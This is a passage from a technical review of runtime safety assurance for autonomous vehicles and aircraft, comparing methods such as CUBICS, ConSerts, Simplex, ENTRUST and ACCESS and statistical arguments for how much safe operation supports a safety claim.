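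Diemert (2026) responds to similar concerns in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* with a method called Certus. Engineers describe their belief in phrases such as "very high", and can make it depend on whether evidence is available or on the current value of an indicator. Software represents each phrase as a fuzzy set, which covers a range of values with different degrees of membership, and uses these sets to work out confidence in higher-level claims. This avoids the false precision of a figure like 0.876, but engineers must still decide how much each claim contributes to the one above it.

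### A separate estimate for each situation

The campus shuttle's combined estimate was wrong after the school opened because it mixed children and adults. Suppose 20 of the 24 new misses involved children. Counted separately, the two periods together give 22 misses in 11,000 encounters with children and 10 in 29,000 with adults. If half the pedestrians are now children, the overall rate is about 1.2 misses per 1,000 encounters. Separate counts keep the old tests useful and show that the rate exceeds the limit.

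*CUBICS* does this for every combination of conditions that engineers choose to distinguish, such as weather and time of day. For each situation, the team keeps an opinion on how reliably the component works. Another opinion describes how often each situation occurs. Software weights the reliability opinions by how often the situations occur to get an overall estimate, and new data can change both kinds of opinion. The method is meant for data from shadow mode, in which a component runs on the road without controlling the vehicle, so its mistakes do no harm.

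The team applied the method to a neural network that finds people and vehicles in BDD100K, a large public collection of labelled driving images. Recall is the share of labelled people that the network found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
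| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog barely affects the pooled recall because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in fog. Recall there was 5 in 22, or 0.227, and the prior raises the estimate to 0.25, with a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.44. *CUBICS* classes fog as a situation where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is high, and recommends restricting use there or collecting more data. But recall in fog looks inadequate, since even the upper end of the interval is far below the pooled recall. The real reason for caution is that the 22 people may come from only a few images, which would provide less evidence than 22 separate encounters.

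These figures give a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same weight as one directly ahead, a limitation that *CUBICS* acknowledges. They therefore do not mean that a car would hit a third of the pedestrians it met.

If an operator moved its cars to a place where 10% of encounters with people happened in fog at dawn or dusk, and the other situations kept their relative shares, expected recall would fall from 0.653 to about 0.61. This calculation is impossible with the pooled estimate alone.

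*CUBICS* also reports that its overall estimate for people has the same expected recall as the pooled estimate but 21 times the uncertainty, and presents this as a sign that pooling is overconfident. The ratio is between 15 and 25 for people, bicycles, cars and trucks, although there is roughly a hundred times as much data for cars as for bicycles. A simpler explanation is probably that each situation starts with its own prior weight of 2. Averaging the situations' uncertainties, weighted by how often each situation occurs, then gives roughly the pooled uncertainty multiplied by the number of situations. If so, the ratio mainly reflects how finely the engineers divided the conditions. The pooled estimate may be adequate if the mix of situations doesn't change.

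In a separate test with invented failure rates, the team started with almost complete uncertainty and simulated 5,000 operations in eight situations. The estimates converged on the true rates but remained less certain for rare situations. This confirms that the calculation works when the failure rates are constant and the software always identifies its situation correctly.

### When the situation is misjudged

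On the road, a system may be unable to distinguish light fog from a grey sky. *CUBICS* therefore divides each observation between the possible situations. If the system assigns probabilities of 80% and 20% to two situations and the component fails, the first receives 0.8 of a failure and the second 0.2.

To test the effect of the system misjudging the situation, the team moved some of the clear-day results into the counts for other situations. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, changed only moderately. The estimate for fog at dawn or dusk was much more sensitive. By the method's formulas, moving 1% of the clear-day results adds about 28 successes and 15 failures to the original 5 and 17, which raises expected recall from 0.25 to 0.51.

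Under the formulas, uncertainty depends only on the number of observations, so it falls as wrongly assigned results accumulate, in this example from 0.083 to 0.030. The estimate for fog becomes much too favourable and also appears more certain. This contradicts *CUBICS*, which states that uncertainty increases as such results accumulate, so the error should not produce false confidence.

Dividing observations between situations does not solve this problem. If the system gave each of the 4,242 clear-day encounters a 1% probability of fog, the fog estimate would receive the same total of about 42 results, with the same recall of 65%. This would happen even if 1% of those encounters really did take place in fog, because the method divides each result by weather alone and ignores how much more likely a miss is in fog. Results from common situations therefore distort the estimates for rare ones.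 It would be safer to count only observations whose situation is unambiguous and to have people check the labels for rare and dangerous conditions.

The prior also matters more when data are scarce. Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 0.22 to 0.28, but the estimate for clear days stays at 0.65. On foggy nights the data contained a single truck, which the network missed. *CUBICS* gives an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is more sensible than concluding from one truck that the network never detects trucks in those conditions. But the 0.33 comes almost entirely from the prior, so it can't serve as a measurement of the network's performance.

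Dividing operating conditions more finely makes gaps in the data more common. Twelve conditions with three values each would produce 531,441 situations, most of them with no data.

### What each method assumes and offers

All three methods need assumptions about whether observations are independent and whether performance is stable.

| Method | Independence | Stability | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
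| Denney and Pai | Each use of a barrier is a separate trial | Tests and operation share one failure rate | Probability of an accident and its change since approval |
| Herd and Heinemann | Windows do not overlap or influence one another | Test and operational evidence concern the same performance | Current confidence in a claim, with a penalty for violations |
| *CUBICS* | Results within a situation are interchangeable | The failure rate in each situation is constant | Performance in each situation and overall |

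Consecutive camera frames are the least likely to be independent, because they show almost the same scene. If one cone stays hidden for three frames, the monitor records three violations with a single cause, and the penalty removes a quarter of the belief instead of a twelfth. Taxi operations are further apart, but several on the same evening may share the same worn markings. In both cases the engineers have less evidence than the same number of independent observations would give them. They could reduce the problem by counting encounters instead of frames, or evenings instead of operations.

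Because a dynamic safety case is meant to detect change, stability is a particular problem. All three methods add new evidence to old without discounting the old. Suppose a camera lens deteriorates and the network's recall on clear days drops from 65% to 50%. After 1,000 more people, the estimate in *CUBICS* would still be 62%. Herd and Heinemann's penalty reacts faster, but only if the deterioration produces violations. A simple safeguard is to calculate a second estimate from recent data alone and investigate when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Giving less weight to old data would have a similar effect, but would make the estimate less precise when nothing has changed.

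The results suit different decisions. A fleet's safety manager could use *CUBICS* to find the conditions in which a detector is weak, then exclude those conditions or send test vehicles to collect data in them. Denney and Pai's calculation is more useful for judging whether a change to one safeguard matters for the whole system, because other safeguards may back up a weak one. Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators use confidence in individual claims to trigger extra supervision or retraining, and that regulators receive periodic summaries and a record of how the operator handled each violation. They also recommend acting only when a fall in confidence persists for a set number of observations, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth.

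Herd and Heinemann regard their method and Denney and Pai's as complementary. For example, engineers could estimate a detector's miss rate for each situation, use those rates in a bow-tie diagram, and run a separate alarm that flags violations promptly. They should use the ordinary estimates in the diagram, because a belief of 0.41 produced by repeated penalties would make the risk model treat the detector as missing more than half of what it should detect, even though the same frames are compatible with a detector that has hardly changed.

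## When does runtime evidence justify a change in what the system does?

A lower estimate of a detector's reliability has no effect on safety until someone or something acts on it. Responses range from carrying on as before to taking every vehicle off the road.

| Action | Example from the campus shuttle | Who or what decides | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | One blurred image, while the laser scanner shows a clear road | Software | Milliseconds |
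| Slow down | The detector and the scanner disagree about a distant object | Software | Under a second |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The planned path would hit an object that the scanner has found | Software | Under a second |
| Stop | The scanner fails, or fog forms | Software, or a remote operator | Under a second to several seconds |
| Restrict operating conditions | The detector misses too many children near the new school | Engineers and the safety manager | Hours to weeks |
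| Withdraw the fleet | A fault that every shuttle shares causes a collision | The company's managers or the regulator | Hours to weeks |

The times are rough, but they determine whether software or people can make each decision. At 20 km/h, the shuttle would travel about 17 metres if a remote operator took 3 seconds to respond. Software therefore has to take the urgent actions, and it can choose only from those that engineers have prepared. People can take longer over decisions that affect the whole fleet, such as the recalls and suspensions of real robotaxis.

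### Weighing an alarm

When danger is rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose the shuttle faces danger in 1 of every 1,000 ten-second periods. Its monitor detects 95% of the dangerous periods and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million periods, it would raise 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 9% of the alarms would be true.

Such an alarm can still justify a response, because a collision is much worse than an unnecessary delay. The best response is the one with the lowest expected harm, including any harm that the response itself causes. In this invented example, a collision at full speed counts as 100 units of harm. Slowing down reduces the harm from a collision to 30 units but adds 0.5 units of its own. An emergency stop reduces the harm from a collision to 5 units but adds 0.2 units on an empty road and 6 when cyclists are close behind.

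| Response to the alarm | Expected harm, empty road | Expected harm, cyclists behind |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Slow down | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Emergency stop | 0.65 | 6.45 |

The same alarm justifies stopping on the empty road but only slowing down with the cyclists behind. In that case, stopping becomes the better choice once the probability of real danger exceeds 22%. A safety case therefore needs to specify the alarm threshold and explain why the response is safer than continuing.

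### Permissions prepared in advance

Engineers can settle many of these choices before a system enters service by writing conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. Each certificate contains guarantees that are valid only while certain conditions hold. Schneider and Trapp showed how to specify the certificates and turn them into models that software can evaluate during operation. An expert or authorised body still checks the safety argument by hand before issuing a certificate. According to *Digital Dependability Identities* (2021), a ConSert differs from an ordinary certificate mainly in having several conditional variants and a form that machines can read and combine.

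The method is meant for machines from different manufacturers that work together. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes a baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. One hazard is that the tractor accelerates unexpectedly. The baler's manufacturer takes responsibility for the combined machine but doesn't know how safe each tractor is. It handles causes inside the baler by conventional means and addresses causes outside the baler by placing demands on the tractor. The tractor's certificate lists the demands the tractor currently meets, and the baler's software can use this information to set a maximum speed.

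A ConSert for the campus shuttle could work the same way. Suppose the shuttle passes a blind corner where a roadside sensor, made by another company, reports pedestrians on the far side.

| Shuttle's guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Safe past the corner at up to 20 km/h | The roadside sensor guarantees to detect pedestrians up to at least 30 metres away, its messages arrive within 100 milliseconds, and the shuttle's own scanner passes its self-test |
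| Safe past the corner at up to 8 km/h | The shuttle's own scanner passes its self-test |

The first two conditions for 20 km/h are demands on another system. The third, the self-test, is runtime evidence that the shuttle gathers itself. Before the two systems cooperate, software checks that their certificates are compatible. A sensor that guarantees detection up to 40 metres and a delay of at most 60 milliseconds meets both demands, so the shuttle may pass at 20 km/h. If heavy rain then reduces the sensor's guaranteed range to 20 metres, the shuttle's guarantee for 20 km/h lapses and it slows to 8 km/h. If the scanner also fails its self-test, the guarantee for 8 km/h lapses too and the shuttle stops before the corner.

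A single bad reading need not trigger a change. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, a guide to ConSerts, describes a filter that takes a majority vote over recent readings. If the shuttle takes 10 readings a second and 1% of them wrongly indicate a failed condition, there would be 360 errors an hour without a filter. A vote over the last three readings would reduce this to about 11 if the errors are independent. It would also delay the response to a real failure by a tenth of a second, in which the shuttle travels about 0.6 metres. The vote would not help against errors that persist across many readings, such as when low sun dazzles the sensor for a minute.

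Fraunhofer IESE estimates that the generated monitor needs about 150 lines of fixed code and 10 more for each element of the certificate. The shuttle's certificate would need about 200 lines, few enough for a reviewer to read. But the certificate's guarantees depend on the reliability of their evidence. If dirt on the roadside sensor shortened its range without affecting any condition in the sensor's certificate, the shuttle would keep passing at 20 km/h. The method also covers only variants that engineers foresaw, and its yes-or-no logic treats a range of 29.9 metres as failing the demand completely. Schneider and colleagues suggest that future versions could calculate with probabilities.

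### A verified fallback

The Simplex design pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler, verified one. A monitor switches to the simpler controller when the system approaches an unsafe state. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the design, which engineers now also use to contain errors from learned components.

Perception Simplex applies the idea to obstacles that a car's neural network misses. Its safety layer uses a conventional laser-scanner algorithm that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

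*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If *k* were 0.02 and *b* were 0.2 metres (invented values), the algorithm would detect an object 1 metre high from 40 metres away, but one 0.6 metres high from only 20 metres. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared would then be guaranteed to stop for the taller object at speeds up to about 64 km/h, and for the shorter one up to about 43 km/h. The proof therefore holds only up to a certain speed and for obstacles above a certain height.

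Perception Simplex may brake unnecessarily for an object in the next lane, because it treats everything in its field of view as being in the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the two layers exchange information. Using the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries, the safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. The safety layer can also send the planner the obstacles to avoid and let it try to find a new path. If the new path is also unsafe, the safety layer brakes.

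Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified learned outputs, because an error in such an output could disable the protection. Bansal and colleagues prove that the car remains protected against a missed obstacle under these conditions:

- The learned output that the safety layer uses neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it.
- The lane estimate is correct and the sensors work.
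- Obstacles are stationary, or are moving away from the car.
- The safety layer never approves an unsafe action.
- The car starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and the fallback always keeps it in such a state.

The third condition excludes a pedestrian who steps into the road. Lane and obstacle detection can be independent in the sense the first condition requires and still share an earlier processing step. An error in that step could hide an obstacle from the detector and also shift the lane boundaries so that the safety layer ignores it. The proof excludes this case only by assuming that the lane estimate is correct.

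The paper also compares the designs when both learned functions fail. In the example, a lane error leads directly to an unsafe outcome with probability *f*1 = 0.2, a missed obstacle does so with probability *f*2 = 0.5, and a lane error misleads the safety layer with probability *f*3 = 0.4.

| Design | Probability of an unsafe outcome if both functions fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | *f*1 + *f*2 − *f*1*f*2 | 0.60 |
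| Perception Simplex | *f*1 | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*1 + *f*2*f*3 − *f*1*f*2*f*3 | 0.36 |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on *f*3. If a lane error always misled the safety layer, Synergistic Simplex would be no safer in this situation than a car without a safety layer.

The designs were tested in a driving simulator with clear weather and no traffic. In each run, the learned controller was made to miss a stationary obstacle.

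| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No design caused a collision in the second test, so the designs differed there only in unnecessary stops. These runs tested only the flow of information to the safety layer, because the driving software could not accept new constraints. In a separate simulator whose planner could accept them, the car avoided an obstacle in its lane and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs.

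### Searching for a safe configuration

ConSerts and Simplex choose among a few prepared responses. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method that instead checks a larger set of options whenever conditions change. Its main example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the water, such as its temperature. A sensor deteriorates during a mission, and no operator can be reached. The vehicle has no learning component, but systems that do can face a similar problem.

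| Requirement | Content | When software verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | At least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres | During the mission |
| R2 | Sensors use at most 120 joules per 10 metres | During the mission |
| R3 | Of the options that meet R1 and R2, use the one with the lowest combined cost in energy and time | During the mission |
| R4 | If the search finds no such option within 2 seconds of a sensor change, reduce speed to zero | Before deployment |

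The verification uses two existing tools. Before deployment, the team used UPPAAL to examine the possible sequences of events in a model of the controller. This showed that the controller cannot get stuck, completes every change it starts, and satisfies R4. During the mission, PRISM calculates expected measurements and energy use from a probabilistic model of the sensors. The controller updates this model with the sensors' latest measurement rates.

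In one simulated mission, the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on when sensor 3 slows from 4 measurements a second to 1. If the vehicle carried on unchanged, it would obtain only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The controller examines all 147 combinations of 7 sets of active sensors and 21 speeds. It discards those that violate R1 or R2 and chooses the remaining one with the lowest value of its objective function, which is to use sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. At that speed, measuring uses about 77 joules per 10 metres, and the total, including the energy for switching sensors, stays within 120 joules.

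The search took less than 1.5 seconds on a laptop, within the 2-second limit. But the number of options roughly doubles with each added sensor. With six sensors there would be 1,323 options, and checking them at about 10 milliseconds each would take 13 seconds. The vehicle would then have to stop after every sensor change, even if a good option existed. Calinescu and colleagues consider the current version suitable for up to hundreds of options and suggest faster search methods for larger systems.

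After each change, the software inserts PRISM's results into a GSN argument, so the vehicle's configuration always has a current justification. But the choice of configuration and its justification both come from the same model. If the model overstates a sensor's accuracy at high speed, the controller will choose too high a speed and the argument will support it. ENTRUST also takes the requirements as given. At the vehicle's top modelled speed of 5 metres per second, R4 limits travel without proper measurements to 10 metres. The wider safety case has to address whether it is safe for the vehicle to sit motionless in a current or a shipping lane.

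### A running probability for a taxiing aircraft

In *Dynamic Assurance Cases: A Pathway to Trusted Autonomy* (2020), Asaadi, Denney and colleagues propose an architecture for dynamic assurance of systems with learning components. Their approach uses assurance measures, which are running estimates such as the probability that a self-taxiing aircraft will stray too far from the centreline. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) separately demonstrates run-time assurance for the same task. That work was motivated by the lack of methods for verifying and certifying learning components.

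A probability allows a more gradual response than the yes-or-no answer of a Simplex monitor does. The aircraft could slow down when the predicted probability of straying reaches one threshold and stop at a higher one. Engineers would need to set these thresholds by comparing the expected harm of each response, as in the shuttle example.

The prediction must also cover enough time for the response to work. At 25 knots, an aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs more than 6 seconds to stop. A prediction covering only the next 3 seconds may leave time to slow down or steer back, but not to stop. If the camera images look unfamiliar, a low predicted probability of straying should not by itself justify continuing.

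Denney and colleagues at NASA earlier focused on assessing risk at runtime. By 2023, they had moved on to safety performance indicators and updating the assurance case, which mainly support the slower decisions that people make between missions.

### Should the safety case act or only report?

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for building systems around a machine-readable assurance case. Software checks the parts of the case that depend on live data and reports whether they are still valid. Under the method's rules, this runtime evaluation "shall not take control of the system in any form". The system consults the result and decides how to respond.

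Their example is another underwater vehicle, tested in simulation. A component called the Last Response Engine sits between the operator and the autopilot and has four modes: operator control, normal autonomous operation, high caution and collision avoidance. In high caution, it reduces speed to 0.1 metres per second. The assurance case includes an argument that this component behaves correctly, but the case does not select the mode. Every 50 milliseconds, separate software checks whether the obstacle readings are within plausible ranges, for example no more than 50 metres in each horizontal direction. If they are not, the claim about the sensors becomes invalid, and the vehicle may halt in response.

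Keeping the safety case separate from control of the vehicle makes sense for several reasons. A complete safety case contains claims about training data, hazard analysis and staff procedures, and a problem with one of these rarely requires braking within a second. Evaluation can also be slow. In Wei and colleagues' measurements, a set of models with 109 elements took 0.1 seconds and one with 5,689 took 4.1 seconds, so only a small part of a large case could be checked every 50 milliseconds. And if the safety case controlled the vehicle, it would become part of the system whose safety it is supposed to establish, and its software would need a safety argument too.

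ENTRUST and ConSerts link the safety argument more closely to the system's response. In ENTRUST, the calculation that supports the argument also selects the configuration. In ConSerts, engineers turn part of the argument into code that determines which guarantees hold, and the system can use the result to set its speed limit. The advantage is that the system has a defined response when an assumption fails. If no component uses a report of the failure, the system's behavior doesn't change. A team that designs the responses separately from the argument may also overlook one of its claims.

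The practical difference between reporting an invalid claim and commanding a stop is smaller than the wording suggests. If the vehicle in ACCESS halts whenever the sensor claim is invalid, a false report will stop it just as a direct command would. A false report of validity is also dangerous. The vehicle's stored readings are all zero until it receives obstacle data, and zeros pass every range check in the example, so the claim would stay valid even if a sensor never sent anything. The engineers could fix this by also checking the age of each reading.

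Engineers therefore need to verify the whole path from measurement to action, whichever component issues the command. It is reasonable to let only a small, verified set of claims trigger urgent actions, and to report everything else to people. Schneider and colleagues propose a similar layered arrangement, in which the outer layers may use AI to predict risk and adjust behaviour, while a simple, conventionally verified layer remains as the last defence.

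### False alarms and repeated switching

A monitor that intervenes often is not necessarily protecting the system effectively. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) compared monitors on a simulated car that sometimes received faulty route commands to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or take a route for which it had too little fuel. They tested each monitor in 108 runs.

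| Monitor | Average interventions per run | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44% |
| Simplex, checking only driving safety | 1.4 | 44% |
| Checks the mission's current state | 30.3 | 44% |
| Predicts both driving safety and the mission's future state | 5.4 | 73% |

The third monitor intervened most often but did not help, mainly because it reacted after the mission was in trouble. The predictive monitor intervened earlier and less often. The results concern completed missions rather than injuries, and the Simplex monitor was not designed to detect a bad route. The results still show why a safety case should measure the effect of interventions as well as their number.

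Repeated switching can be a hazard in itself. If the shuttle slows whenever measured visibility falls below 50 metres and speeds up as soon as it rises above 50, patchy fog could make it brake and accelerate every few seconds. Passengers might fall, and drivers behind could not predict what the shuttle would do. Switching between two controllers can also make a vehicle unstable, even when each controller is stable on its own.

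The usual remedy is to make it harder to leave a cautious mode than to enter it. The shuttle could slow down when visibility drops below 50 metres but return to normal speed only after visibility has stayed above 70 metres for 30 seconds. Similarly, ACCESS's underwater vehicle may switch from operator control to autonomous operation only if it is almost stationary, outside every exclusion zone, more than 7.5 metres from any moving obstacle, and more than 0.3 metres from any fixed one.

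Waiting for an alarm to persist, as Herd and Heinemann recommend for confidence in a claim, also reduces switching. But a delay that is harmless before retraining a model can be fatal before braking. To avoid this, engineers can let the vehicle become cautious at once and delay only its return to normal operation. The vehicle also needs a way to detect that a fault has cleared. From time to time, ENTRUST's controller briefly switches degraded sensors back on to check whether they have recovered.

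### When the fallback is dangerous

Stopping is the most common fallback, and many safety arguments treat it as safe by definition. The proof for Synergistic Simplex holds only if the fallback keeps the car in a state from which a safe action exists. A stopped car meets this condition if all obstacles are stationary. On a motorway, however, another vehicle may hit a stopped car from behind, and in a city the car may block an ambulance, as robotaxis did in San Francisco. The simulator tests had no traffic, and each run ended when the car stopped fully, so they could not reveal either problem.

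Handing control to a person is not necessarily safer. A car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road has to warn them early enough to understand the situation and take over. Schneider and colleagues report that critics doubt whether today's sensors have enough range to give this much warning. They regard a fallback that doesn't involve the driver at all as the cleaner solution, but the vehicle then has to reach a safe place by itself.

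A fallback therefore needs its own claims and evidence. For the shuttle, engineers would have to show that it can stop without being hit, that it will stop in an acceptable place, and that someone will move it within a certain time. A sequence of fallbacks is often safer than a single one. The shuttle could slow down, pull over if the scanner still works, and stop in the lane only if nothing better is available. Each step relies on different equipment, so a fallback must not depend on the component whose failure triggered it.

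### Trading margin for performance

Runtime evidence can also justify less caution. A fixed rule has to be set for bad conditions, but a system that monitors current conditions can adapt. Schneider and colleagues give the example of fixed rules for the distance between cars. Human drivers often come closer than the rules allow, so a car that strictly follows the rules may react with overcautious manoeuvres, which do not necessarily make it safer. The researchers propose adjusting the distances to the current risk and the car's current capabilities.

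At 20 km/h, the shuttle needs about 5.1 metres to stop if it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared on a wet road, and 2.2 metres if it can brake at 7 on a dry one. Software can therefore shorten the gap by 2.9 metres when the road is dry, but the safety case then depends on a new claim, that the shuttle recognises a wet road reliably. If it mistakes a wet road for a dry one, the gap will be 2.9 metres too short.

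Denney and Pai are concerned that such trade-offs start practical drift, which is a reason to require more evidence for relaxing a limit than for tightening it. The shuttle can slow down after one foggy image, but it should need more than one clear image to speed up. Engineers can set a minimum gap that the software may never reduce, and record how often it uses the shorter dry-road gap. If the shuttle kept dry-road gaps through most of a rainy month, they would know that either the sensor or the rule was wrong.

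## How much safe operation is needed to support a claim?

Companies usually cite a long period without accidents when they want to relax a limit or enlarge a fleet. The rarer the accident has to be, the longer this record must be to support the claim. Engineers can use a few thousand encounters to check that a system misses no more than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, but checking a limit on deaths can take hundreds of millions of miles.

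### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a car has a probability *r* of causing a death in each mile it drives, and that the miles are independent. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ʳⁿ

For 95% confidence, engineers choose *n* so that a car with a rate of exactly *r* would have only a 5% chance of getting that far:

e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

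For the campus shuttle's limit of 1 miss in 1,000, this means 3,000 encounters without a miss.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the rule to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

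The 95% means that a car no better than the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the car is safe. Even a car with a tenth of the human death rate would have a 26% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of failing the test.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, uses the same zero-failure rule. Engineers can't extend a failed test, because that would raise the chance of passing an unsafe car. They have to start a new one, after modifying the system if the failure was serious enough. Measuring a death rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the human rate requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles.

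Researchers had reached the same conclusion about aircraft more than 20 years earlier, as Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. It would take 3 billion flight hours to demonstrate that an aircraft meets the aviation target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Strigini (2025), who made the argument with Bev Littlewood in 1993, recalls in the same discussion that flying before certification added almost nothing to the confidence engineers already had. For software, Western aviation regulators therefore require good development practice instead of a statistical demonstration.

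### An update in the middle of the count

The rule assumes that *r* stays constant. Suppose a company updates its software after 200 million miles without a death, and the new version drives another 75 million, also without one. Only the last 75 million miles concern the version on the road. On their own, they rule out only rates above 4 deaths per 100 million miles, almost four times the human rate. To count the earlier miles as well, the company needs evidence other than mileage that the update did not make the car more dangerous.

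Real fleets change at least this often. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 that cover three software versions and an estimated 116 million driverless Waymo miles. If each version had driven a third of those miles without a death, its own record would rule out only death rates above about 8 per 100 million miles.

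In the mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) lists further weaknesses. The roads keep changing, and human death rates vary so much with conditions that a company can choose a flattering comparison. Strigini agrees that the assumption of constancy is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a mileage claim that fails even when every mile counts as evidence will also fail under realistic conditions.

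In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) consider defending the constant rate on the grounds that a conventional safety subsystem might keep the car's overall accident rate stable while the learned part changes. They accept this only as a first approximation, because a new version of the learned part creates different problems for the subsystem to handle. Terrosi and colleagues' simulator experiment supports this caution, because the same monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes with a later version of the network.

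### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers know a good deal about a car before it reaches a public road, for example from simulations and checks of its emergency braking. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate. Engineers can rarely justify so much detail. When the data contain few or no failures, details they chose for convenience can determine the result.

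Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a few beliefs that engineers can defend. It considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to road testing with two beliefs:

- There is a probability θ that the car meets an engineering goal of at most ε deaths per mile. In their example, ε is 1.09 per 10 billion, a hundredth of the human rate.
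- The rate cannot be below 1 death in 10¹⁵ miles, because even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tyre or engine failure.

The company wants to claim that the rate is at most *p*, the human rate. If the car has driven *n* miles without a death, the lowest confidence in this claim is

*C* = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

This result comes from a prior with only two possible rates. It puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above *p*. Of all the cars that violate the claim, one with a rate just above *p* is the hardest to detect because it has the best chance of driving *n* miles without a death.

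Zhao and colleagues report the results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%. The other two rows follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

With strong prior evidence, the car needs only 69 million miles of driving, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. But engineers who are 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver are already at least 90% sure that it is as safe as one. The driving only reduces their remaining doubt from 10% to 5%, so most of their final confidence comes from work done before the road test.

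Prior evidence doesn't help with every claim. Under these beliefs, no amount of driving supports a rate better than the engineering goal, because the engineers have given no reason to expect one. Claims only slightly weaker than the goal also require a lot of driving. To claim a rate of 1.2 deaths per 10 billion miles with 90% prior confidence, the car would need to drive about 68 billion miles without a death, compared with 25 billion under the zero-failure rule.

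A single death has an even larger effect, raising the total for the human-rate claim from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by the study's general formula. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal would almost never cause a death, so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. This result depends heavily on the second belief. If engineers could justify a lower limit of 1 death in 10¹² miles instead of 10¹⁵, the total would be about 0.9 billion.

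The 90% also needs a justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the record of how many similar systems with similar verification turned out to be as safe as their developers believed. Little such history exists for learned driving software, so they place more hope in simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Developers have misjudged even conventional software. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, although its developers had considered it ready to fly.

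### Starting small

A company that can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles can make a more modest claim, for example that its vehicles will probably cause no accident in the next six months. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this reasoning for aircraft. The Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million flights, but tests before certification might provide only about 1,000, too few to support a claim about millions. Together with evidence from development, however, those tests may support a claim about a small fleet's first six months. Six months of safe flying can then support a claim about a larger fleet.

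Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this reasoning into a method called confidence bootstrapping. Engineers first estimate *P*, the probability that the self-driving function has no fault that could cause a mishap. A mishap is whatever event they want to rule out, such as a serious accident. After *T* trips without a mishap, their confidence that the next *F* trips will also be free of mishaps is at least the lowest value of

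[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ᵀ⁺ᶠ] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ᵀ]

Here *q* is the unknown probability of a mishap on each trip if there is a fault. The method uses whichever *q* gives the lowest confidence. The exponents *T* + *F* and *T* are numbers of trips. The result depends almost entirely on the ratio of *F* to *T*.

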